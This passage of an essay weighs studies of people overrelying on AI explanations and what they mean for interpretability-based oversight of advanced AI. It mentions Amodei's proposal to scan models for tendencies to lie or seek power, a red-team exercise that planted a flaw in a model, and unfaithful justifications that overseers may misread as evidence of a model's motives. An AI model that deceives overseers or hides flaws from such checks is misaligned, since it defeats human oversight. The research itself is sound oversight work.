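# What Sunnie S. Y. Kim's findings imply for the safety value of interpretability

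## The claim that explanations make AI oversight safer

Interpretability is the study of how an AI model produces its outputs. It includes methods for examining a finished model from the inside, and models designed so that people can follow their workings. Safety is one of the main reasons for pursuing it. Someone who can see why a model gave an answer ought to be better at noticing when the answer is wrong, or when the model is doing something its developers did not intend. An overseer is the person or system that must decide whether to accept an AI's output or behaviour, and the hope is that explanations improve these decisions.

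Sunnie S. Y. Kim has tested part of this claim on people. In her experiments, first with image classifiers (the HIVE study, 2022) and later with answers from language models (2024 and 2025), people who saw explanations often accepted wrong outputs. Kim writes in her slides *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations in the 2025 study tended to increase people's reliance on both correct and incorrect answers. According to her Microsoft Research profile, she earned her PhD in computer science at Princeton and then worked at Apple. She is now a senior researcher at Microsoft Research in New York, where she studies how to measure and reduce risks such as overreliance on AI.

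Kim's papers are about users and what they do with AI outputs. She does not conclude from them that interpretability succeeds or fails as a safety method. Applying her results to the oversight of advanced AI means extrapolating beyond what she tested.

### Four conditions

Here, an explanation is anything presented with an output that is meant to show why the model gave it or why it is right. A trace of the model's computation is the first kind. The reasons a chatbot gives with its answer are usually the second kind, and Kim warns that such explanations are "not necessarily faithful" to what the model did.

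The safety claim rests on a chain of four conditions. Neither Kim nor the claim's proponents set it out in this form, but each link has to hold for the argument to go through:

1. The explanation is faithful, meaning that it correctly describes how the model reached its output.
2. The overseer understands it.
3. It looks different when the output is wrong.
4. The overseer acts on the difference.

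A usable explanation helps its reader tell right outputs from wrong ones. An explanation can be faithful to the model's internal computation without being usable, and the reverse is also possible, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and gives 418, when the right answer is 408. A complete printout of the model's internal arithmetic, millions of numbers long, would be faithful, but nobody could tell from it that the answer was wrong. Suppose the model instead prints these steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 78, total 418. The steps are unfaithful because the model didn't calculate the answer that way, but a reader can see that 17 × 4 is 68 and reject the answer.

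The unfaithful working is good enough for someone who only wants correct sums. It would not help someone who worries that the model gives right answers during testing for reasons that will make it behave badly later, because it misdescribes how the model reached those answers. So faithfulness matters most when the overseer is judging the model rather than a single output, for which the other three conditions matter more.

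The requirement that explanations look different for wrong outputs can be put exactly. Write E for the explanation the overseer sees. By Bayes' rule,

odds(wrong, given E) = odds(wrong) × P(E, given wrong) / P(E, given right).

If explanations like E appear equally often with wrong and right outputs, the last ratio is 1, and reading E should not change how suspicious the overseer is, however clearly E is written.

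### The claim in a proponent's terms

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, makes the safety case for interpretability in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025). A modern model's behaviour comes from training rather than line-by-line programming, and the trained model is a vast table of numbers whose workings are mostly obscure. Developers therefore struggle to predict harmful behaviour or rule it out. Testing a model from outside is of limited help in detecting deception, and Amodei compares it to finding out whether someone is a terrorist by asking them.

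Amodei's remedy is a "brain scan" for models, a checkup that would very likely find problems such as tendencies to lie or seek power. Developers would scan a model, correct it and scan it again, as a doctor orders an MRI before and after treatment. He said Anthropic's goal was to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and bet strongly that interpretability would become a reliable diagnostic tool within five to ten years.

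The progress he reports is mostly in getting a faithful description in the first place. Anthropic's researchers found more than 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that correspond to concepts, in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. They also traced "circuits", chains of features that lead from a question to an answer. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the model activates a feature for Texas before answering Austin. No person can read through that many features, so Anthropic uses another AI system to label them. People therefore already rely partly on AI to understand the explanation.

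Amodei acknowledges that a gap remains between theory and practical use. His evidence that it can be closed is an exercise in which a "red team" deliberately planted a flaw in a model and several "blue teams" tried to find out what was wrong. Multiple blue teams succeeded, and some made productive use of interpretability tools. The exercise covered the whole process from explanation to decision, but the teams' success does not show how much the tools helped.

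Interpretability researchers have since moved some way towards measuring that. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda described how his team turned to a "more pragmatic vision", based on proxy tasks that test whether a method helps with today's models.

Amodei has in mind trained researchers with ample time to inspect a model's internals, whereas Kim's participants were users reading the material that came with an answer. These settings are very different, which limits how far her results apply to his. Still, someone or something has to interpret the researchers' findings and decide whether to deploy the model, and even accurate findings give no protection if they are misjudged at that point.

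### Overreliance and automation bias

Reliance means acting on an AI output. Overreliance is accepting a wrong output, and appropriate reliance is accepting right outputs while rejecting wrong ones. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, a position paper that Kim co-wrote, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) insist that overreliance is "the actual action conducted", a phrase they borrow from earlier work, rather than a feeling or an attitude. A programmer who distrusts an AI assistant but merges its insecure code in a hurry has still overrelied on it.

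Experimenters usually measure reliance by whether the person's final answer matches the AI's. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that this measure also counts people who would have made the same mistake alone. Some experimenters avoid the problem by collecting an answer before the advice appears and counting how often people switch. In experiments that don't do this, a raw overreliance rate means little without a comparison group.

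The same team searched the AI Incident Database, a collection of reported failures and harms involving AI, to see how often overreliance does harm outside the laboratory. Three language models read the title and description of each of 1,339 incidents, and the team counted an incident as overreliance only if all three agreed. That gave 147 cases, or 11%. One author then labelled 100 incidents by hand without seeing the models' votes and matched them on 78, which is moderate agreement after correcting for chance. The appendix describes this sample as half positive by the models' labels, yet reports a positive rate of 37% for those labels. The count shows that overreliance turns up regularly among reported incidents, but it is too rough to support much more, and it doesn't show whether explanations contributed to any of them.

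Ibrahim and colleagues ask AI developers to treat overreliance as a central research problem. They want measures that track reliance across whole conversations, models that convey their uncertainty, and interfaces that slow people down at critical decisions. They expect overreliance to remain a problem even as more capable models make fewer mistakes, because the remaining mistakes will be more convincing and harder to detect.

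Researchers studying cockpits and control rooms had similar worries decades earlier. In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) called overreliance on automation "misuse" and neglect of it "disuse". Misuse can lead operators to monitor badly or make biased decisions, while disuse commonly follows too many false alarms. An explanation that made every output look suspicious would encourage disuse, so it would not solve the overseer's problem.

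Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system's advice without enough checking. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed the experiments and found that people follow bad advice (errors of commission) and miss problems the system did not flag (errors of omission). The bias affects both experts and novices, whether they work alone or in teams. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent it, and they traced it largely to attention. If that is right, overseers may fail to catch an AI's errors even when its explanations are good, and telling them to be careful will not solve the problem.

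### Two experiments that pull apart

Several experiments had found that people decide more accurately when an AI explains its recommendations. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) begins by pointing out that in those experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the person and the AI together, so anything that made people follow the AI more often would have raised their accuracy.

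The team therefore chose tasks on which people and the AI were about equally good. They recruited 1,626 crowd workers and kept about 100 in each condition after screening. Participants classified 50 beer reviews or 50 book reviews as positive or negative, or answered 20 questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. Unaided people in pilot studies scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on the LSAT. One group saw the AI's recommendation with a confidence score. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlights on the words that most influenced the AI (for reviews) or a short written argument (for the LSAT).

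Explanations did not measurably improve overall accuracy. On beer reviews, people who saw only the AI's confidence score were right 89% of the time, and people who also saw highlights for its chosen answer were right 88% of the time. On beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the chosen answer led people to accept the AI's recommendation more often, whether it was right or wrong. This made them more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy on the AI's mistakes by 5%. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's errors on books unaided, and so learned to discount its recommendations.

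The design of the LSAT explanations partly explains the harm. The test-preparation book that supplied the questions explained only the correct answers, so one of the researchers wrote supporting arguments for the wrong options, matching the book's explanations in tone and length. Wrong answers therefore had much the same kind of argument behind them as right ones. For any reader who did not work through the logic, the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule was close to 1.

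The team also tried an "adaptive" explanation, which highlighted evidence for both answers whenever the AI's confidence was low. In each set of reviews, these two-sided explanations appeared with 7 of the AI's 8 errors but also with 18 of its 42 correct answers, so seeing one should have raised a reader's estimate that the AI was wrong from 16% to 28%. People agreed with the AI less often when they saw one, but their final accuracy was no better than that of the group shown only the AI's confidence, who could get much the same warning from the score.

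Among participants who mentioned using the explanations, only 17% on the review tasks and 2% on the LSAT said they used them to validate the AI's decisions. Bansal and colleagues thought checking took more effort on the LSAT.

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, dispute the view that overreliance is an unavoidable feature of human thinking. They argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right, perhaps without noticing. If checking an explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will skip it and accept the AI's output. On this view, earlier experiments found no benefit from explanations because they used tasks of this kind. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

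Five studies tested this with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's proposed path highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, that path ran through a wall.

In the study of task difficulty, highlighting did not detectably change overreliance when the mazes were small (10 by 10 squares) or medium (25 by 25). When they were large (50 by 50), it reduced overreliance by an estimated 1.74 on the scale of the study's statistical model (95% credible interval 0.89 to 2.76). The effect appeared again in a later study with 114 people, who also overrelied less when a correctly solved maze earned them 50 cents than when it earned one cent.

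Another comparison varied the effort needed to check an explanation while keeping its content similar. Some participants got the path in words ("left, up, right") beside the maze. The words described the same kind of route, including the wall crossing, but the reader had to trace each step. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no difference in overreliance between these written directions and no explanation. In the version that was easiest to check, they turned the path blue from the point where it crossed a wall, and overreliance fell to 0%. That result is promising, but only 15 people saw this version, in an exploratory study, so it isn't a reliable estimate of the rate.

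The maze results are good evidence against the idea that explanations always make people more credulous, and they fit poorly with the most pessimistic reading of automation bias. But the researchers designed the task so that the highlighted path always matched the simulated AI's answer and a wrong answer always came with a visible fault. The studies tested only whether people would look for the fault and act on it, and people did when looking took little effort.

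Explanations helped most on large mazes, where the task was hardest. That result has some appeal for scalable oversight, the search for ways to supervise AI on tasks that the overseer could not do or check unaided. Extending it to advanced AI is an inference that neither Kim nor Vasconcelos and colleagues make, and it depends on errors being as easy to see as a line crossing a wall, which anyone can spot even in a maze they could not solve. A flawed legal argument or a subtly unsafe piece of code may have no fault that is so easy to see, and checking an explanation of it may take as much effort as checking the argument or code itself.

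## HIVE: explanations of image classifiers tested on people

In the maze studies, the researchers made sure that every wrong answer came with a visible fault. When a trained model is wrong, its explanation may show no visible fault. In *HIVE* (Human Interpretability of Visual Explanations, 2022), Kim, Meister and colleagues ran studies with 950 people to test four existing methods for explaining image classifiers, which are models that sort photos into classes such as bird species. The team writes on the project page that an explanation meant to help someone decide should be understandable to people and let them tell right predictions from wrong ones.

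### The four methods

GradCAM and BagNet both produce heatmaps, which colour the parts of a photo that counted towards a class. GradCAM is a post-hoc method, which researchers apply to a trained model that wasn't designed to be explained. Its heatmap estimates which regions mattered. BagNet is a classifier that is interpretable by design. It scores small patches of the photo as evidence for each class, adds up the scores and predicts the class with the highest total. Its heatmaps show these patch scores.

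ProtoPNet and ProtoTree are also interpretable by design. Both compare a new photo with prototypes, small pieces of training photos that the model has learned to treat as typical. ProtoPNet finds the region of the photo that best matches each prototype, scores the similarity, and predicts the class with the highest weighted sum of scores. It learns ten prototypes for each of 200 bird species. ProtoTree arranges its prototypes in a decision tree. At each node, it takes one branch if part of the photo is similar enough to the prototype and the other if not, until it reaches a species.

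These three models therefore expose part of their own computation, which makes their explanations faithful in a way that GradCAM's need not be. The explanations are faithful only down to the patch scores and similarities, and don't show how a neural network computes them.

Kim and colleagues ran 19 studies, each with 50 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. Each study tested one method on one task. The team tested every method on photos of birds, and tested the two heatmap methods on photos from ImageNet as well, a large collection covering many kinds of object. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The team hid the names of the classes so people would have to use the explanations rather than their own knowledge.

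### Believing one explanation at a time

In the agreement task, participants saw ten photos, each with an explanation of one prediction, and rated how confident they were that the prediction was right or wrong. The model had classified five of the photos correctly.

| Method and photos | Believed when right | Believed when wrong | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradCAM, birds | 72.4% | 67.2% | 5.2 |
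| BagNet, birds | 75.6% | 57.6% | 18.0 |
| ProtoPNet, birds | 73.2% | 53.6% | 19.6 |
| ProtoTree, birds | 66.0% | 62.8% | 3.2 |
| GradCAM, ImageNet | 70.8% | 55.2% | 15.6 |
| BagNet, ImageNet | 66.0% | 64.4% | 1.6 |

People believed more than half of the wrong predictions in every study. The gap between how often they believed right and wrong predictions matters more than either rate alone, because someone who believed everything would score perfectly on the right predictions. Half of the predictions were right, so a bird prediction that a participant believed had about a 52% chance of being right with GradCAM and 58% with ProtoPNet. Designing a model to be interpretable did not reliably widen the gap. ProtoTree's gap was smaller than GradCAM's on birds, and BagNet's was close to zero on ImageNet. Participants' scores varied widely, so small differences between methods mean little.

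The hidden names made the task harder, because someone looking at a GradCAM heatmap could see where the evidence was but not which species the model had chosen. The supplementary material for *HIVE* reports another version that added three example photos of the predicted class. With GradCAM, belief in correct bird predictions rose to 83.2% and belief in incorrect ones fell to 63.2%. The gap grew to 20 points, but people still believed most of the incorrect predictions.

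Kim and colleagues call this pattern confirmation bias and conclude that explanations "engender human trust, even for incorrect predictions". Their results do not establish that the explanations caused the trust, because no group judged predictions without them. The team left out such a group because the class names were hidden, so its members would have had no relevant information. Comparing participants with chance is a reasonable way to test whether explanations help them spot errors, but it cannot rule out that they would have accepted most predictions from any AI system, with or without a heatmap. Kim's later work on language models does compare answers with and without explanations.

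### Choosing among four explanations

The distinction task has a clearer baseline, since guessing would be right 25% of the time. Participants saw one photo with four explanations, each for a different class, and had to pick the correct class. The four classes were the model's four highest-scoring classes when it was right, and its top three plus the true class when it was wrong.

With GradCAM on birds, people chose correctly 71.2% of the time when the model was right and 26.4% when it was wrong. With BagNet, the figures were 45.6% and 32.0%. On ImageNet, they were 51.2% and 30.0% with GradCAM, and 38.4% and 26.0% with BagNet.

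Kim and colleagues suggest that explanations of correct predictions may be more coherent and convincing. Another, simpler reason to expect a drop, which they do not discuss, is that when a model mistakes one bird for another, a faithful explanation presents its evidence for the wrong bird. The team also asked people which class the model had chosen. When the model was wrong about a bird, people shown GradCAM heatmaps named its choice 53.6% of the time, about twice as often as they found the right answer. The heatmaps gave people some information about the model's choice but almost none about whether to reject it.

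An overseer needs the most help in those cases. Kim and colleagues conclude only that the methods are not yet reliable enough to help people make decisions, so applying the result to the oversight of advanced AI is a further inference. That inference also rests on the heatmap results alone. The team tested the prototype models only on photos that the model had classified correctly, partly because ProtoPNet's explanations took so long to read. People picked the right class 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree.

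### Faithful explanations that people could not use

BagNet's heatmaps show the evidence that the model adds up for each class, but participants often could not tell by eye which class it had chosen. The model always picks the class with the most activated heatmap, so they only had to find the one with the most red and least blue. On birds, they did this 50.4% of the time when the model was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. On ImageNet, the figures were 46.8% and 34.0%. Kim and colleagues think the heatmaps for the leading classes look too similar.

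ProtoTree failed for a different reason. Participants could not see the resemblances its decisions depended on. Its similarity scores barely correlated (0.06) with participants' own ratings of the same pairs of image parts, and the team found no significant relationship for ProtoPNet either. People did seem to understand the form of the reasoning, since they scored 86.5% on a simple decision tree for classifying fruit and gave higher similarity ratings to the prototypes of the class they chose.

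Participants also saw much less than the full explanation. ProtoTree has 511 decision nodes and takes up to ten steps to reach a species, which overwhelmed people in pilot studies. The team therefore showed participants the model's earlier decisions and asked them to make only the last two. For ProtoPNet, the team removed the similarity scores, the weights and the total evidence for each class. The poor results therefore come from abridged explanations, and a patient expert might have done better with fuller ones.

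Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object to this simplification. They argue that hiding the scores departs from how the models classify a photo, and that fine-grained similarity ratings are unreliable because people use the scales differently. In their own test, participants saw ProtoPNet's ten strongest matches, each with a relative confidence score and a number identifying its class. Participants named the model's choice 96% of the time, but the researchers had kept only photos for which those ten prototypes were enough to reproduce the model's decision.

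That is a large improvement, and it suggests that presentation caused some of the trouble in HIVE. But a person can get this answer by noting which class number has the most high scores, without seeing any resemblance. When Davoodi and colleagues asked directly about resemblance, using simple choices instead of ratings, people accepted only 40% of ProtoPNet's matches and 43% for the best of the seven methods. Their experiment supports HIVE's finding about similarity, but it did not test whether people could tell when the model was wrong.

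A more recent experiment varied faithfulness directly. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes by whether they contained a particular peak or valley. A heatmap was meant to mark the stretch of curve that determined the AI's decision, and its overlap with the true stretch was 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice rounds with feedback, participants predicted the AI's decisions on new curves.

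Participants were right 69.0% of the time with fully correct heatmaps, 62.5% at 85% overlap, 54.4% at 70% and 52.5% at 55%. Guessing would give 50%. Faithfulness clearly helped, since performance was close to chance without it. Yet many people stayed near chance even with fully correct heatmaps, and only 14 of the 51 people in that group could describe the pattern the AI used. The heatmap showed where the evidence was, but not what to look for there. Some curves were ambiguous, so a perfect score may not have been possible, but that doesn't explain why some participants did well and others learned almost nothing.

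### Automatic scores and people's preferences

Researchers often grade heatmaps automatically, for instance by checking whether the hottest point falls on the object in the photo. Kim and colleagues compared three such measures with their GradCAM results. In the agreement task, the scores barely correlated with people's confidence in a prediction, and in the distinction task they had no meaningful relationship with people's choices. This is because a model can rely on the right part of a photo and still name the wrong species. In the bird photos, the hottest point fell on the bird in 92% of heatmaps for correct predictions and 83% of those for wrong ones.

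Participants still valued explanations. At the end of each study, the team asked how accurate a model without explanations would have to be before they would use it instead. On average they wanted 6.2 percentage points more accuracy for low-risk uses such as identifying birds for educational purposes, 8.2 for medium-risk uses such as grocery checkout, and 10.9 for high-risk uses such as autonomous driving. One person wrote that with an unexplained model "there's no way for me to question or check its progress". By then the participants had learned their scores on the task, and their ratings of their own understanding had fallen from 3.8 to 3.5, between "fair" and "good". A developer would judge explanations much more favourably by asking whether users want them than by measuring whether users catch errors.

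### Tests on newer methods

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that 50 people per study is a small sample and that their set-up is far from real use. They would prefer to test domain experts, such as bird specialists choosing a tool for their own work. The four methods are also old for the field, so later tests matter.

Pach and colleagues (2024), in *LucidPPN*, used a HIVE-style task to evaluate a prototype model that separates colour from shape and texture. Sixty people saw the evidence for a model's two leading classes, without scores, and picked the one they thought the model had chosen. They were right 67.9% of the time with the new model and 60.0% with the earlier PIP-Net, compared with 50% by chance. The study used only photos that both models had classified correctly.

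In *DisParQ*, Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) tested a method that assigns each part of a photo to one learned visual concept, such as a wheel. They showed 120 people examples of a concept and asked which of four marked regions in a new photo matched it, with "none of the above" as a fifth option. People picked the same region as the model 69% of the time, compared with 60% for PIP-Net and 52% for another recent method. So newer explanations are easier to follow, but both experiments measured whether people could predict the model's behavior, and neither repeated the part of HIVE in which people had to find the right answer when the model was wrong.

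Results on spotting errors were more hopeful for *CoExVQA*, the system in *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), which answers questions about a document and highlights the evidence for its answers. Participants reliably told its right answers from its wrong ones, and could often recover the correct answer from the highlights alone. This fits the maze results, because a reader can check a highlighted passage directly against the question, whereas someone who doesn't know a bird species has nothing to check a heatmap against.

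### How much explanation people can handle

Kim also worked on explanations made of named concepts. Such an explanation might account for the prediction "bedroom" by adding 4.2 points for a bed, subtracting 1.5 for a coffee table, and so on through 37 concepts. Existing methods draw on hundreds of concepts or more. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) adapted the HIVE design in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* to find out how many concepts people can use.

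Some of the 125 participants saw only example photos. The others marked which concepts on a list were present in a photo, while the interface added up the points for four possible scenes. They found 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, 61.0% when it had 16, and 56.8% when it had 32, while the median time per photo rose from 17 to 46 seconds. The resulting scores pointed to the model's prediction 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. People who saw only example photos guessed the prediction correctly 60.0% of the time and were faster.

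The researchers had selected photos for which filling in the list without mistakes would always give the model's prediction. All the lost accuracy therefore came from people misreading the photos. This is unusually clear evidence that an explanation can match a model's output and people can still get the wrong prediction from it. The paper's proposed limit of 32 concepts is less well supported. When offered versions with 4 to 64 concepts, 82% of participants preferred 8, 16 or 32. But nobody had to work through more than 32, and accuracy at predicting the model's output hardly changed between 8 and 32.

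Shortening or simplifying an explanation can also make it less faithful. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) measured this trade-off in *UFO*, without human participants. They treated an explanation as more understandable if it recorded each concept as present or absent, and less understandable if it used probabilities or unrestricted numbers. They measured faithfulness by how closely the explanation reproduced the model's outputs. This is a weaker standard than describing how the model produced those outputs, since different processes can give the same outputs.

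For a model that sorted scenes into indoor and outdoor, the average distance between the explanation's outputs and the model's was 4.20 when concepts were marked present or absent and 0.93 when they could take any numerical value. For a model with 365 kinds of scene, the figures were 4.12 and 2.20. The trade-off between simplicity and faithfulness did not hold at every step. On the indoor and outdoor task, using probabilities gave a distance of 6.79, worse than the simplest version. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest giving the more faithful version to developers who are debugging a model and the simpler one to lay users.

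The choice affects the content of an explanation as well as its precision. The team compared six combinations of settings, and any two of the resulting explanations typically shared only one or two of their ten most important concepts. When concepts were marked only as present or absent, an explanation fitted to all of the model's scores relied mainly on bed, building and pillow to explain "bedroom", with building counting against it. One fitted only to the model's top choice used cap, buffet and saucepan.

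## Language model answers: hedges, explanations and sources

After HIVE, Kim turned from image classifiers to language models. Unlike HIVE, her two later experiments both compared people who got a particular kind of help from the AI with people who did not.

### Hedged answers to medical questions

In *I'm Not Sure, But* (2024), Kim, Liao and colleagues asked 404 people eight yes/no medical questions. One was whether US regulators approved the drug dupilumab for asthma before chronic sinusitis. Three groups saw AI answers presented as coming from a fictional search engine, and a fourth group saw none. The researchers had lightly adapted the answers from replies that Microsoft's Copilot in Bing gave in July 2023. Four of the eight answers were right. The answer about dupilumab was wrong, but it gave an exact date and a linked source for each approval. Everyone could use the web or any other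 resource.

When the AI was wrong, people who saw its unhedged answers were right 33.0% of the time, compared with 64.7% for people without AI. When the AI was right, the figures were 88.5% and 77.9%. Overall, the unhedged answers made people less accurate (63.9% against 74.2%) and slower on each question.

People without AI reported searching the web for 92.9% of questions, while people who saw plain AI answers did so for 19.1%. The experiment therefore compares reading an AI's answer with searching the web, and much of the harm may have come from people searching less.

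In the other two groups, half of the AI's answers opened with a hedge. First-person hedges, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems to me", raised overall accuracy from 63.9% to 72.8%, still slightly below that of the group without AI. Impersonal hedges, such as "It's unclear, but it seems like", raised it to 67.9%, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge did not indicate whether an answer was wrong. Hedges seem to have helped by prompting people to check other sources. In the first-person group, people searched the web for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. When the AI was wrong, that group was right 52.0% of the time if the answer was hedged and 43.6% if it was not. When the AI was right, hedging lowered the group's accuracy by three percentage points. Hedges that matched a model's actual chance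 of error might help more, but the experiment did not test any.

Participants tended to agree that they had a good understanding of when the system's answers might be wrong. The three groups averaged between 3.68 and 3.80 on a five-point scale, where 4 meant "somewhat agree". The group that saw no hedges had the highest average, but got only a third of the questions right when the AI was wrong. This suggests that an overseer's confidence in spotting a model's errors is poor evidence of the ability to spot them, although Kim and colleagues do not apply the result to AI oversight.

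### Justifications that people read as faithful

The 2025 paper begins with a small study. In June 2024, Kim and her co-authors watched 16 people think aloud as they each used ChatGPT to answer three factual or mathematical questions. ChatGPT's first answer was wrong in 13 of the 48 cases, and people ended up agreeing with it in 9 of those 13.

Participants then retried the same questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking ChatGPT to explain why its answer might be wrong. They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. These figures are only suggestive because there were so few participants, but questioning the model did little to correct mistakes.

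The explanations in this study are justifications, so they do not necessarily describe how the model reached its answer. Nine of the 16 participants, including some with technical knowledge of language models, still thought ChatGPT's explanations were at least somewhat faithful to how it reached its answers. Some found the step-by-step layout of mathematical answers persuasive, and others pointed to the citations. A few participants firmly disagreed. One thought the developers had trained ChatGPT to give answers that "look like an explanation" because people find those useful.

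Kim is concerned that this mistake leads users to rely on answers they should doubt. An overseer, who is judging the model rather than a single answer, could also take a justification as evidence about the model's motives when it may not be. Kim does not discuss this further danger.

### Eight kinds of reply

In the main experiment, 308 people answered difficult yes/no questions with replies from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources, which made eight kinds of reply (a 2 × 2 × 2 design). Each person answered eight questions, one with each kind of reply. The questions were assigned at random, so differences between the kinds should not reflect easier questions or more careful readers.

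The researchers used ChatGPT to generate the explanations. For each question, they asked it to explain why the right answer was correct and, separately, why the wrong answer was correct. These explanations could not have been faithful accounts of how a model chose its answer, because the prompt supplied the answer. According to the paper, they were similar to what ChatGPT wrote when asked only the question.

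| Theta's reply | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong | Confidence when right (1–7) | Confidence when wrong (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| With explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| With sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| With both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

In the first row, people agreed with bare wrong answers more often than with bare right ones. This is because the researchers picked questions that fewer than half of pilot study participants answered correctly, so the wrong answer was usually more plausible. Many participants would have chosen it without Theta, so the useful comparisons are between rows.

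Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11.0 points and with wrong answers by 4.6. A rough calculation from the published rates gives the second increase a standard error of about 3 points, so by itself it could be due to chance. Among replies with sources, however, adding an explanation raised agreement with wrong answers by 8.7 points. The average of the 4.6-point and 8.7-point increases, between 6 and 7 points, is harder to attribute to chance.

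People also became more confident in their final answers, whether Theta was right or wrong. When it was wrong, they were most confident if they had both an explanation and sources, although only 23.1% of their answers were then correct. Explanations also made people less curious. When Theta gave a bare wrong answer, 65.3% of people wrote a follow-up question they would like to ask, compared with 27.6% when the wrong answer came with an explanation.

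Participants rated how well each reply justified its answer. Among replies without sources, explanations of right answers averaged 5.52 out of 7 and explanations of wrong answers averaged 5.51. For these readers, the explanations therefore failed the condition that they should look different when the output is wrong.

### Explanations that contradicted themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, while none of the 12 for right answers did. For example, when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, Theta wrongly said yes, then gave Brazil's population as about 213 million of the continent's 430 million or so, or about half. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it was consistent.

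Kim and her co-authors see this as promising, and suggest that software could detect and highlight contradictions. The comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers did not assign contradictions at random. They occurred on only three questions, which may have differed in other ways.

It is also discouraging that people accepted the contradictory replies' answers 69.7% of the time. Every reply with a contradiction in this set gave a wrong answer, and the researchers expected most people to be able to notice the contradiction. One possible reason, if overreliance is a matter of effort, is that a reader has to compare 213 with two thirds of 430 to see the problem.

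### Sources help, but few people open them

Sources were the only addition that both raised agreement with right answers (by 6.2 points compared with bare answers) and lowered agreement with wrong ones (by 10.0 points). *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), an experiment on chatbots that analyse data, found a similar pattern. Links to the underlying analysis made correct claims seem more accurate to readers and incorrect claims seem less accurate.

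In Kim's experiment, 189 of the 308 people never opened a source, and only 45 opened at least one whenever sources were available. When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't, so even the people who clicked accepted most of the wrong answers. People chose whether to click, so some of that gap may reflect other differences between the two groups.

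Chatbots give people fewer sources to open in everyday conversations. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, analysed chatbot replies from logs of real conversations, selecting those that made a checkable claim and got a response from the user. Of these replies, 31.9% appealed to research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Users visibly questioned or disputed 28.7% of the replies. The logs do not record clicks or searches outside the chat, and may omit some links that users saw.

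The sources in Kim's experiment were also unusually good, in that all were real and relevant and they tended to be accurate. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, studied what happens when a citation seems to support a wrong answer. They had 46 physicians answer questions about skin disease, then see an AI's answer with its citations and judge whether the citations supported it. The physicians could then revise their own answers, and their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

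The dangerous cases were those where a physician had been right and the AI was wrong. Physicians who saw no support for the AI's answer in the citations kept their own answer in 23 of 25 such cases, while those who thought a citation supported the AI kept theirs in only 8 of 23. The samples are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have read the citations more generously. Still, these were trained people judging evidence in their own field, and they gave up a correct answer in about two thirds of the cases where they saw support for the AI.

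### Average accuracy and caught errors

Chanda and colleagues point out that this kind of help can raise average accuracy while making the more dangerous error more common. The calculation below uses Kim's rates to show how this can happen. The calculation is not hers, and it assumes that the rates at which people accept right and wrong answers don't depend on the AI's overall accuracy.

Write *p* for the share of the AI's answers that are right, *a* for the share of right answers people accept, and *w* for the share of wrong answers they accept. On a yes/no question, anyone who rejects a wrong answer gives the right one, so

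user accuracy = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *w*).

Suppose the AI is right 95% of the time. With bare answers, users are right 0.95 × 67.2% + 0.05 × 21.8% of the time, or about 65%. With explanations, they are right 0.95 × 78.2% + 0.05 × 17.2% of the time, or about 75%. Meanwhile, the share of wrong answers they accept rises from 78% to 83%. Over 1,000 questions, it comes to this:

| Outcome | Answer alone | With explanation |
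|---|---|---|
| Right AI answers accepted | 638 | 743 |
| Right AI answers rejected | 312 | 207 |
| Wrong AI answers accepted | 39 | 41 |
| Wrong AI answers caught | 11 | 9 |

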